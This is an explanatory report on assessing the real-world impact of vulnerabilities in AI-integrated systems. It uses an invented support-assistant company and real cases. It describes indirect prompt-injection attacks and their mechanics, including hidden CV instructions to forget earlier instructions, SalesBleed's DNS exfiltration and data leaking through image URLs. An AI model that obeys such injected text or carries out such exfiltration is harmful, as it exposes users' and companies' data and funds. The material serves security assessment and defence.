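# Assessing the real-world impact of security vulnerabilities in AI-integrated systems

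## What is assessed: a flaw, the system around it and the harm

An AI-integrated system is a product that combines an AI model with ordinary software, data stores, tools and users. Examples include an email program that summarises messages and a chatbot on a shop's website. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can use to make a system break its security rules, and it can be in the ordinary software or in the model. Assessing its real-world impact means working out what harm it can do in a particular product, including which data could leak, whose money could move and what service could stop, and how likely each harm is.

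A flaw's impact depends on the system around the model as well as on the model itself. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same text can be harmless in a chatbot cut off from other systems and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, often over many steps, and a tool is a function the model can call, such as a database search, a payment or an email. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) defines a large language model (LLM) system as a set of software components, including the user interface, the databases and the code that processes input and output, and recommends assessing weaknesses in all of them. One of its cases is a leak of ChatGPT users' names, email addresses and payment details, which came from a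 fault in open-source software that the product depended on, not from the model.

### How an application built on a language model works

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each. It predicts the next token from everything so far, adds it to the end, and predicts again. Ordinary code around the model does everything else the product appears to do.

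In an example from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), a user asks a financial assistant about a company's operating cash flow. Before the model receives the question, the application assembles a much longer text. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's instructions (here, to be a helpful and concise financial assistant). The application also adds the earlier turns of the conversation and any passages in a document store that look relevant, in this case from a company announcement and a set of quarterly results. The model receives the instructions, the documents and the user's question as one stream of tokens.

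Markers in the token stream, which *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls role tags, show where each piece of text came from. Separate tags mark the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's answers, its private reasoning, and material returned by tools, such as web pages. The tags are also meant to set priority. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as instructions. But the tags are themselves only tokens, and whether they work as intended depends on the model's training.

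The model's answer is also text, and its effects depend largely on what the application does with it. The application may show it to a person as plain text, or place it in a web page, where the browser turns an address into a link or fetches an image. It may also run a tool. To request one, the model writes in an agreed format, giving, for instance, the name of a search function and a customer's number. The application recognises the format, runs the function, adds the result to the stream and calls the model again. An agent is this loop repeated until the task is done. Nobody reviews a request before it runs unless the developer has added an approval step.

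### Why a stranger's text can redirect the model

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as an email, so the attacker needs no direct access to the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, when chatbots were first gaining web search and plugins. They observed that feeding retrieved text to a model blurs the line between data and instructions, and they demonstrated working attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat. They also listed email as a route, since an attacker could write to someone whose assistant processes the mail.

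*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a more everyday example. A recruiter's system asks a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. One candidate adds hidden text to a CV, telling the model to forget its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model treats this text as an instruction, although the CV was supposed to be data.

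NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection because in both cases data and instructions travel in the same channel. In SQL injection, a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the language of such commands, can make the database run it. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous, but the disagreement is about the remedy and hardly at all about the cause. SQL injection can be fixed with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation to enforce, so David C expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. A patch usually resolves an ordinary code flaw, but with prompt injection the assessor also has to consider how well the rest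 of the system limits the remaining risk.

An experiment by Ye and colleagues supports this view. They trained simple classifiers on the internal states of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, using identical passages wrapped in different role tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of a tag. They then tested the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. The reasoning passages received an average 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags, which should have marked all of it as a user's words. In this model, the style of the writing determined the classification, and the tags had little effect.

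A single chat about gardening would be weak evidence, but a second result bears more directly on security. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data through ordinary injected commands, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Training does lower failure rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed about 0.05% of the time against attacks typed straight into the chat and 3.77% of the time against instructions hidden in content that an agent processed. These were different tests, so the ratio between the figures is not very informative, but the model was plainly weaker against hidden instructions. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol.

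A lower failure rate does not create a security boundary. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), told a London security conference in June 2026 that no mechanism yet reliably enforces different privileges for the system prompt, the user's request and retrieved content. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) also reports Fogel's view that the practical danger has shifted from bad answers to the chains of actions that a successful injection can now set off.

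### How a jailbreak differs

People often say "prompt injection" when they mean a jailbreak, which the developer Willison (2024) complained about. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce content its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a drug. In NIST's scheme, the attacker in a jailbreak is the user. An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, and the user is often the victim. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note, however, that a jailbreak can be a kind of prompt injection or the goal of one, and that in a connected agent a jailbreak can turn into a command to send or delete something.

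The useful distinction for an assessor is whose access the attacker ends up using. Jailbreaking an isolated chatbot gets the attacker some forbidden text, while injecting instructions into another person's assistant lets the attacker use that assistant's access to files, accounts and mail. Security engineers call an assistant misused in this way a confused deputy, meaning a component with privileges that acts on behalf of someone who has none. David C concludes that once a model can call tools, the impact of an injection is as bad as the worst an attacker could do with those tools. That is the maximum harm, and ordinary safeguards such as spending limits or a human approval step can keep the actual harm well below it. The maximum depends on the tools, so it can differ greatly between two products that use the same model.

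### Vulnerability, severity, risk and impact

People use these four words almost interchangeably in everyday speech, but an assessor has to distinguish between them. A web shop's search box can illustrate all four.

Suppose an online shop's search box pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command. That weakness is a **vulnerability**. Its **severity** is how bad the consequences can be and how easily someone can exploit it, usually given as a score or a band. The severity here is high because anyone with a browser could copy the entire customer table. It would be lower if only a logged-in administrator could reach the search box. **Risk** combines severity with how likely an attack is in a particular deployment. If the same software runs on a public website that criminals probe every day and on a training laptop that never goes online, the flaw is equally severe on both, but the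 risk on the laptop is close to zero. **Real-world impact** is the harm that follows in a given deployment. A successful attack on the public shop would expose its customers' addresses and might close the shop for two days. An attacker who somehow reached the laptop would take nothing of value, because its customer records are made up.

Definitions vary slightly between authors. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, for example, also count weaknesses that someone can trigger by accident as vulnerabilities, and they define risk in terms of likelihood, exposure and impact. Anyone comparing two assessments should first check which definitions each one uses.

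Three public reference systems help people talk about the same flaw in the same terms:

- CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known vulnerability its own identifier, such as CVE-2024-8309, one of several that Moia and colleagues list for software used in building and running LLM systems. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, runs the programme, and authorised bodies, many of them software vendors, assign the numbers.
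- CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), which MITRE also maintains, is a catalogue of classes of weakness. SQL injection is CWE-89 and the confused deputy is CWE-441.
- CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) is the standard scale for severity, from 0 to 10, which a formula computes from properties of the flaw such as whether an attacker needs a password. Its publisher is FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams.

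A CVE number only identifies a flaw. The CVSS score in most published records measures the flaw's general severity, without accounting for the particular deployment. Most of the difficulty in assessing AI-integrated systems comes from the deployment.

### One assistant in three deployments

Imagine a company that has put a language model to work on its customer-support mailbox. The company is invented. It could set up the assistant in any of three ways:

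| | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each incoming customer email | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searches customer records | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output can load outside links and images automatically | No, an employee sees a plain-text summary | Yes | Yes |
| Issues refunds and sends emails without approval | No | No | Yes |

All three use the same model and have the same flaw, which is that text in a customer's email can redirect the model. A message might complain about a late parcel and also contain a line addressed to the assistant, written in white on a white background. The employee would see only the complaint, but the model receives both, in the same stream as the company's own instructions. The attacker needs no password or inside knowledge, only the support address, which the company publishes on its website.

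In September 2026, the security firm Zenity Labs published an attack on a real system that closely resembles Deployment B. The attack, which it named SalesBleed, targeted Agentforce, the AI agents that Salesforce sells with its customer-records software. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how an outsider hid instructions in the text of a public enquiry form, which fed straight into the customer records. No employee had to click on anything for the attack to work. When an agent later processed the record as part of its routine work, the instructions made it look up company names and deal sizes and leak them through DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, bypassing a Salesforce filter meant to stop leaks through outbound links.

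Salesforce fixed the filter on 18 August, after a report from Zenity in June. The fix blocked one route for leaking data, but Zenity's researchers stressed that the same danger exists in any agent that processes outsiders' records, displays links or images, and has tools that reach sensitive data. In their test, they asked for company names and deal sizes, but they could have asked for anything the agent's search tool could reach.

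Deployment C has counterparts too. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends testing customer-service chatbots and earned over $50,000 in bug bounties, rewards companies pay for reports of flaws. Many of these chatbots will email a customer a transcript of the chat. De Ceukelaire forged a sender's address and typed a simple instruction, which got a chatbot to send what amounted to a phishing email to someone else from the company's trusted address.

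A test of the model by itself would give the same result for A, B and C, and a single severity rating based on that test would have to be wrong for at least one of these deployments.

An assessor first maps what the surrounding system lets the model read, do and send. The assessor then builds a threat model, which sets out what needs protection, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it, and uses it to trace attack paths from the attacker's first access to the harm. Next, the assessor rates the severity of the flaw, using CVSS and scales made for AI, and tests whether the paths work in practice. A scanner sends the system large numbers of prepared or generated attacks and reports which succeeded. Repeated trials give an attack success rate, the share of attacks judged successful. In red-teaming, people or AI agents play the attacker against the whole system with a specific goal, such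 as getting a refund paid to the wrong person. Finally, the assessor compares the rating with real incidents and changes it if the two disagree.

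## Mapping the deployment: what turns a flaw into harm

Seven features of a deployment determine most of the harm that a redirected model can do. They are who can add text to its input, which data it can reach, which tools and credentials it has, where its output goes, which actions a person must approve, what it keeps in memory, and whether anyone can undo its actions. An assessor records all seven for the product as it runs today, before scoring or testing anything.

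### Filling in the inventory

The people who can put text in front of a model usually outnumber its users. In Deployment A, they include everyone who knows the support address. Deployment B adds anyone whose text is stored in the customer records, because each search brings that text into the model's input, including comments typed months earlier. The SalesBleed attack on Salesforce's agents used this route. The mapping should also include text from inside the company. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, placed hostile instructions in ticket notes, monitoring alerts, security logs and chat messages, and an agent with no defences took unsafe actions at high rates in response to all four.

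Under data, the inventory should list everything the assistant's account can open, which is often far more than its task requires. If a company has 40,000 customers, answering one complaint takes one customer's record, but if the search tool accepts any name, an injected instruction can make the assistant retrieve all 40,000. Restricting each search to the record that matches the sender's address would limit each email to one record, although an attacker could still forge a particular customer's address. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, recommends limiting permissions to the task, because with broad permissions a single misdirected step can give access to far more than the request involves.

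The list of an agent's tools should include those that only read data, because they can expose sensitive information. One defence in *NetInjectBench* blocked only the agent's configuration tool. Unsafe changes to access rules fell from 83% to zero, but the rate of exposing sensitive information stayed at 100% because the agent could still use the tools that read the network's layout.

Credentials are easy to overlook because they often sit in files. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) models a deployment close to C, in which a solo developer runs a booking business and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to answer support email. The assistant's working folder holds a file with the password to the live database and keys to outside services. An agent that can read files and run commands can use every credential in that folder, regardless of which tools it is officially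 given.

The same case shows why output needs its own entry. Van hamme and colleagues considered running the agent's commands in a sandbox with no network access. This closed one way of sending customer records out, but the risk rating stayed at 9, the top of their scale, because two other channels ran outside the sandbox. These were the email tool and Telegram, the chat app in which the developer read the agent's replies. Telegram automatically fetches any image linked in a message. An injected instruction can therefore have the agent write an image address that points to the attacker's server and contains a customer's details, which the attacker receives when Telegram requests the image. The rating fell to 3 only with the addition of a list of permitted email recipients and a filter on addresses in the agent's replies. The ratings are expert judgements on a coarse scale, but the two channels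 left open by the sandbox follow directly from the design.

Data can also leak through less obvious channels. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a leak from Anthropic's Claude. Its web-reading tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by spelling out the name one link at a time. The requests to the site revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetches. In May 2026 Willison also reported that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. When the user opened such an email, it could load an outside image, and the request for that image could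 leak data.

For approvals, the inventory should record how often the person has to decide and what they see when they do. Willison reports a study by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent, and partway through each session one permission request turned into a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer would have blocked 89% of the same actions. Coding agents ask for permission every few steps, and an employee who approves three refunds a day may well check each one more carefully, so the report's readers should not assume the same 13.6% rate for a support desk. The study is still a good reason not to assume that human approval will stop a dangerous action.

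Memory extends the time over which an attack can work. According to *Agents That Know Too Much*, an attacker with no special access can plant content in an agent's memory through an ordinary conversation, and the agent may retrieve and act on it much later. The assessor needs to know how long such content survives and whether one customer's messages can affect another customer's session.

The last entry is whether anyone can undo what the assistant does. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list irreversible actions, such as sending confidential information, deleting files and moving money, among their five main drivers of risk. Suppose Deployment C can issue any number of refunds of up to £100 each. An attacker who gets 500 refunds of £100 through before anyone checks has taken £50,000. With a cap of £2,000 a day and a weekly check of the accounts, at most £14,000 can go missing between checks, but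 no similar cap can bring back an email that has been sent.

Being able to undo an agent's actions also matters for mistakes that involve no attacker. In one scenario from Van hamme and colleagues, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so customers with paid bookings receive cancellation notices and the payment software tries to refund them.

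For the invented company, assuming that the assistant keeps nothing from one email to the next, the inventory looks like this:

| | Deployment A | Deployment B | Deployment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can put text before the model | Anyone with the support address | As A, plus anyone whose text is in the customer records | As B |
| Data within reach | The email itself | All 40,000 customer records | As B |
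| Tools and credentials | None | Record search, with an account that can read | As B, plus the company's refund and email accounts |
| Where output goes | One employee's screen, as plain text | A screen that loads outside links and images | As B, plus any email address and the payment system |
| What a person must approve | Every action, since only the employee can act | As A, except that images load unasked | Nothing |
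| What it remembers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Can anyone undo it? | The assistant takes no actions | Not a leak | Not a leak or a sent email; some refunds |

### The deployment tuple and its risk function

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang put much of the same information into a compact form. They define a deployment scenario as a tuple, meaning an ordered list, of six parts:

*S* = (*M*, *C*, *D*, *T*, *A*, *H*)

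*M* is the model, *C* the pipeline that builds the prompt and its context, *D* the data sources the system can reach, *T* the tools and external interfaces, *A* the authority delegated to the system, and *H* human oversight and incident response. (These letters are unrelated to the names of Deployments A, B and C.) The invented company's three deployments share *M* but differ in most of the other components. Tools and authority are listed separately because two assistants can have the same refund tool while one may refund up to £20 and the other up to £2,000.

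The tuple is easier to fill in incorrectly than the longer inventory. It has no letter for memory, which has to go under context or data. In Deployment B, the entire escape route is a screen that loads images. That screen belongs under *T* as an external interface, but an assessor who reads *T* as a list of callable functions will leave it out.

To get from a description to a priority, the survey proposes a second expression:

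*R* = *f*(*E*, *F*, *I*, *D*, *O*)

Exposure (*E*) is how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system. Feasibility (*F*) covers the knowledge, access and money an attacker needs, and whether the attack can be repeated. Impact (*I*) includes lost data, money and service, as well as legal and reputational damage. *D* now stands for the maturity of the defences, meaning whether they are tested, auditable and able to withstand an attacker who adapts. Observability (*O*) is whether the company could reconstruct what happened, such as which email led to which refund. Risk rises with the first three factors and falls with the last two.

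This expression is a checklist of factors written as a formula. The survey does not specify *f* and gives no units, weights or data to fit them to. The choice of *f* can change which deployment ranks as riskier. Suppose an assessor scores exposure, feasibility and impact from 1 to 5. Deployment A gets 5, 5 and 1, since anyone can email it and the worst result is a bad summary. A version of Deployment C that accepts messages only from logged-in customers gets 3, 3 and 4. Adding the scores ranks A as riskier, by 11 to 10, while multiplying them ranks the restricted C as riskier, by 36 to 25. The survey gives no basis for choosing between these methods, so a report should not present a number calculated this way as a measurement. The expression is still useful for spotting missing factors, especially observability, which people forget most easily.

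The survey also sorts common products into priority levels. A public chatbot without tools gets "medium", while an assistant that searches private documents and an agent that handles email both get "high". Deployments B and C would therefore get the same priority level, although only one of them can pay out money.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two shorter tests have become popular because a developer can apply them in a few minutes. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three capabilities in one system:

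- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out.

A system with all three lets an attacker plant an instruction that makes the model fetch the data and send it out. Willison's definition of external communication includes web requests, loaded images and even links for the user to click. Researchers have found this combination in many products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the flaw became known as EchoLeak.

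Removing any one capability breaks the attack chain, and the outgoing channel is generally the easiest to give up. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by restricting outbound network requests. OpenAI acknowledges that an injection can still reach the model in this mode and distort its answer.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third capability. It says an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can communicate externally or change state, meaning alter something outside the conversation, such as a database entry or a bank balance. If an agent needs all three, a person must approve its actions or there must be some other reliable check. Meta also allows an agent to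 change which properties it has during a session, for instance by browsing the web first and then disconnecting before it opens internal systems.

Both tests correctly flag the added risk in going from A to B. Deployment A reads untrusted email but has no private records and no way to send data out, so it has one of the three properties. Deployment B has all three under either test, because its screen loads outside images, which can carry data out. Turning off image loading would leave B with two properties, a very simple fix for its most serious problem.

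These tests do not distinguish deployment B from deployment C, because both have all three properties. Yet an attacker can use C to take money and to write to customers from the company's own address. The tests detect a dangerous combination but do not measure how much damage it can do, so the assessor has to go back to the inventory to determine that.

If the company removes the record search from Deployment C but keeps the refund tool, there is no private data to steal and the trifecta no longer applies, but an email can still trick the assistant into paying a refund. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, conceded that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomed Meta's addition of state changes. But Willison objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe", although it can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg,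 a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that do not matter, such as the contents of a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the refund system is sensitive and the cut-down Deployment C still has all three properties, which an assessor will miss if they check the second property only for private data.

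Other harms fall outside both tests, however they are interpreted. In Deployment A, a hidden instruction could add a false claim to the summary that a manager has already agreed to a £400 refund, and the employee might pay it. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response as a lower-consequence outcome that the rule does not address. That is fair for most chatbots, but less so where someone acts on every summary. Meta also excludes an agent's own mistakes, so the wrongly cancelled bookings would not count. Neither test covers availability, although a flood of long emails could run up the company's bill for the model or delay replies to real customers.

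Meta intended the rule to apply only until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, and some evidence suggests this is getting closer. According to Willison, Trajectory Labs, a firm working for Anthropic, made 720 injection attempts in July 2026 against three Claude models running in a coding tool with its automatic reviewer on, and none succeeded. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that the reviewer could catch an instruction to install a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job. The more immediate problem for the invented company is that the tests covered only that coding tool and its reviewer. A support assistant built on the same model would not automatically have the same protection.

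### What published advisories record and omit

An inventory also has to cover the software packages the product is built from. For these, the assessor can consult public advisories, which are notices that identify a flawed package, the affected versions, the class of weakness and the severity. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined how well GitHub's advisories describe flaws in software that works with language models.

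They searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295, affecting 133 packages. The researchers sorted the packages by hand, because a keyword match does not prove that a package has much to do with language models. They excluded 35 advisories for unrelated packages and randomly sampled 100 of the remaining 260. Two annotators independently labelled each of the 100 with categories from OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of 0.76.

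The most frequent code-level weakness across the 295 advisories was code injection (CWE-94), with 24 cases, followed by command injection and the unsafe loading of untrusted data, with 22 each. All three types of weakness are much older than language models.

The OWASP labels describe how a flaw becomes exposed. Supply chain risk, which comes from compromised or flawed models, data, tools or dependencies, applied to 44% of the sample. Excessive agency, meaning too much autonomy or permission, applied to 20%, and prompt injection to 18%. More than one category applied to 37% of the advisories. Prompt injection appeared with excessive agency in ten advisories, and in seven of those the annotators also found careless handling of the model's output. These seven follow the path the inventory is meant to reveal, from a stranger's text through the model to a tool.

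With a sample of 100 from 260, the 18% for prompt injection is compatible with a share of about 12% to 24% in the whole set. The share for supply chain risk is large partly because the researchers used GitHub's database, which lists packages that other developers install. A flaw in a hosted service, which the vendor fixes on its own servers, may never appear there. The study therefore describes what people report about open-source packages and doesn't measure how often attackers use each route.

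Security advisories have no field for whether an AI model is involved. GitHub's *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025), for example, describes a flaw in a package that gives a model a tool for finding which program is using a numbered network port. The tool pastes the port number into a system command, so if the value supplied has a second command attached, the computer runs both. The advisory's text explains that an attacker could use prompt injection to make a model supply such a value, but its structured fields contain only two command-injection classes, CWE-77 and CWE-78, and a severity score of 9.3. A company that filters advisories automatically by those fields would see an ordinary coding error.

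GitHub's *GHSA-793V-GXFP-9Q9H* (2025) has even less detail. Its one-sentence description of a flaw in spacy-llm, a package for using language models in text processing, mentions an attacker putting a crafted payload into a template field. The flaw is correctly classified as code injection, but as Shifat and colleagues point out, the template builds prompts, and the label does not show that the attack takes that route.

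Adding a field for model involvement would only partly solve the problem, because whoever writes an advisory cannot know how each customer has connected the package. Suppose two companies install the flawed port tool. One calls it from a nightly script with a fixed list of port numbers. The other lets a model fill in the number after reading a customer's email. The advisory is equally accurate for both, but only the second company has given strangers a way to exploit the flaw.

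A larger dataset suggests that few recorded vulnerabilities involve the model. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 vulnerabilities matched to 230 open-source AI components. Existing records did not reliably show whether an attack had to pass through a model, so five researchers reconstructed the attacks by hand. They found 41 cases (1.4%) where it did. This share is far below the 18% in the GitHub sample, mainly because the two groups counted different things. Ma and colleagues started from every recorded flaw in a long list of components and left out any case with thin evidence, so 41 is best read as a minimum.

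Those 41 were unusually serious, with 21 rated critical. In 20 of them the application ran code or expressions written by the model, and in another seven it ran database queries from the model. In the inventory's terms, the problem was where the output went. An assessor who finds an advisory for one of the product's packages should therefore check more than its score, including whether an outsider's text can reach the flawed function through the model.

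## Threat modelling: tracing complete attack paths

An inventory lists what a redirected model could reach. To find out what an attacker could do with that access, assessors have to connect the entries into complete attack paths. They usually draw how data moves through the system, mark where the level of trust changes, list what could go wrong at each point, and then link the threats that lead to one another.

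### Drawing the data flows

*Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026) describes four kinds of element in a data flow diagram. Processes are running code, data stores are files or databases, external entities are people or code outside the developer's control, and data flows connect the other three. Analysts later added trust boundaries, which mark where data passes between areas with different levels of trust.

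Here is Deployment B in two lines, with a double bar at each trust boundary:

```
outsider ‖ mailbox → application → model ‖ record search → customer records
customer records → application → model ‖ employee's screen ‖ outside web server
```

The bars next to the outsider and the outside server are obvious because data crosses between the company and the internet there. The bars after the model are easier to miss, since the model, the search tool and the screen all belong to the company. They are needed because a stranger's email can redirect the model, so it is safest to assume its output deserves no more trust than the least trusted text in its input.

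### Listing threats with STRIDE, ATLAS and MAESTRO

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, each of which breaks a property that the system should have. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on threat modelling for distributed organisations, credits STRIDE to Kohnfelder and Garg at Microsoft.

| Threat | Property it breaks | Example in Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An outsider forges a real customer's email address |
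| Tampering | Integrity | Hidden text in an email changes what the model is told to do |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (proof of who did what) | No log connects a record search to the email that caused it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A customer's details leave the company in a request for an image |
| Denial of service | Availability | Thousands of long emails use up the budget for the model |
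| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An outsider's email makes the assistant open records that the outsider could not |

Prompt injection has no row of its own in the table. It falls under both tampering and elevation of privilege, so an analyst who has never heard of it could fill in the table without considering it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, divides tampering by whether an attacker's data crosses the boundary where the software builds the prompt or the one where it runs a tool. This distinction is useful in Deployment B because a filter on incoming email protects only the prompt, and a rule about which records the assistant may open must be enforced at the search tool.

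In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested three methods on a small company's real product. The product is quite similar to the support assistant: it reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. Its diagram had 46 elements: 10 processes, seven data stores, 27 data flows and two external entities. Checking every element for six kinds of threat would take 276 checks, so analysts often check each element only for the threats that typically affect its type.

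The researchers focused on the parts that used a language model and compared each method's output with OWASP's ten main risks. The method built on STRIDE found data leaks, poisoned data and denial of service, but missed prompt injection altogether. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI found prompt injection in all four processes examined. None of the three methods identified excessive agency, careless handling of the model's output, supply chain risk, leaks of the system prompt or misinformation.

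One case is not enough to rank the methods, and the researchers left out doubtful matches, which lowers all three results. The gaps are still worrying for a company like the hypothetical one. Deployment B leaks data because of where its output goes, and Deployment C loses money because of what it is allowed to do without approval. A team that relied on any of these methods could easily have missed both problems.

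Catalogues of known attacks on AI can fill some of the gaps. The best known, MITRE's ATLAS, groups techniques (ways of attacking) under tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve at that stage). According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 66 techniques under 15 tactics, and 33 case studies. The catalogue has grown since. Each technique is labelled by how much evidence supports it. "Feasible", for example, means the technique has worked in a research setting. Zenity, the company that found SalesBleed, worked with MITRE on the first 14 entries specific to agents. ATLAS has entries for the two threats to Deployment B that a general checklist is most likely to miss: indirect prompt injection, and data leaks through the way an application displays a model's response.

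Systems with several agents need a wider view. MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides a system into seven layers. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, lists them:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks
4. deployment infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
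6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem.

The analyst assigns each component to a layer and looks for threats within and between layers. *AAGATE* (2025), which describes a governance platform for agents, justifies its use of MAESTRO by arguing that STRIDE often misses risks that cross layers or emerge from an agent's behaviour.

The layers also help to locate a threat. *Beyond the Mandate* assigns poisoned context to the foundation model layer, because the attack depends on how the model responds to it. It assigns a change to a tool's published description to the agent ecosystem layer. The model reads misleading text in both cases, but the second classification directs attention to the tool's publisher.

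Deployment B has one model and one tool, so MAESTRO adds little except a reminder to ask about logs. MAESTRO would be more useful if the company let a courier firm's agent ask the assistant about parcels. A threat could then start in the courier's system, pass through the model and end in the customer records. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did not test MAESTRO, so their study does not show whether it would have caught excessive agency.

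### Joining the threats into a path

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for a data leak: access to a secret, a trigger, the authority to act, a way to send the data out, and someone able to receive it. Deployment B meets all five.

| Condition | How Deployment B meets it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
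| Access to a secret | The search tool can open any of the 40,000 customer records | Limiting each search to the sender's own record, though a forged address would still expose that one |
| A trigger | The model reads an email with a hidden instruction and follows it | A filter or a more resistant model, though neither is fully reliable |
| Authority to act | The application runs whatever search the model requests | Having an employee approve each search |
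| A way out | The screen loads outside images and links | A plain-text screen |
| A receiver | The outsider runs a web server that records every request | Nothing within the company's control |

Suppose the hidden line asks for a particular customer's record. The assistant looks it up and puts the customer's home address and phone number into an image URL, which the employee's device then requests from the outsider's server. In Deployment A, this path stops at the model.

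Most systems give an attacker alternatives at some of these points, so the assessor also needs to know which steps to block together. A minimal cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks every path to the harm, with no unnecessary conditions in the group. In Deployment B, removing the record search is enough to protect the records. Stopping data from leaving requires disabling both images and links. Stopping an attacker's instructions from reaching the system requires blocking them both in new emails and in comments already stored in the records. Deployment C can also send email, so data could still leave with images and links turned off.

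Matsuoka uses cut sets to analyse a much larger danger, in which an attacker plants a dormant instruction in many agents and activates it later. If infected agents can also pass instructions to one another, a defender has to block both those exchanges and the activation messages, or else remove something that every route needs, such as the agents' authority to delete data. MITRE (2026) looked for similar shared steps in a study of the OpenClaw assistant, mapping attacks to ATLAS and identifying the techniques that attackers rely on.

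Evidence that each link works separately does not show that the whole path works. Matsuoka points out that a link's success rate may change when an attacker combines it with others, and that researchers may have tested each link in a different system. By early August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public case of the complete dormant attack, although there was some evidence for every part of it. The path in Deployment B has better support, because SalesBleed ran from an outsider's form to leaked records in a real product. The invented company would still have to test its own version.

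### Scoring paths with attack-defence trees

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and branches down into the ways of reaching it. An attack-defence tree also shows defences, attached to the steps they make harder. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses these trees to assess the design of a healthcare assistant. The assistant answers questions from patients and clinicians, draws on health records, and calls outside services such as translation. An orchestrator, the code that plans and assigns tasks, connects these parts.

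In earlier work the researchers had listed threats with STRIDE, ATLAS and OWASP's list, and placed them at eight security boundaries. They then built one tree for each of three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and blocking access to those records. Each path has preconditions, meaning how the attacker gets a foothold, followed by an execution step, such as injecting a prompt. For the difficulty of each step they borrowed the exploitability formula from version 3.1 of CVSS:

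*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

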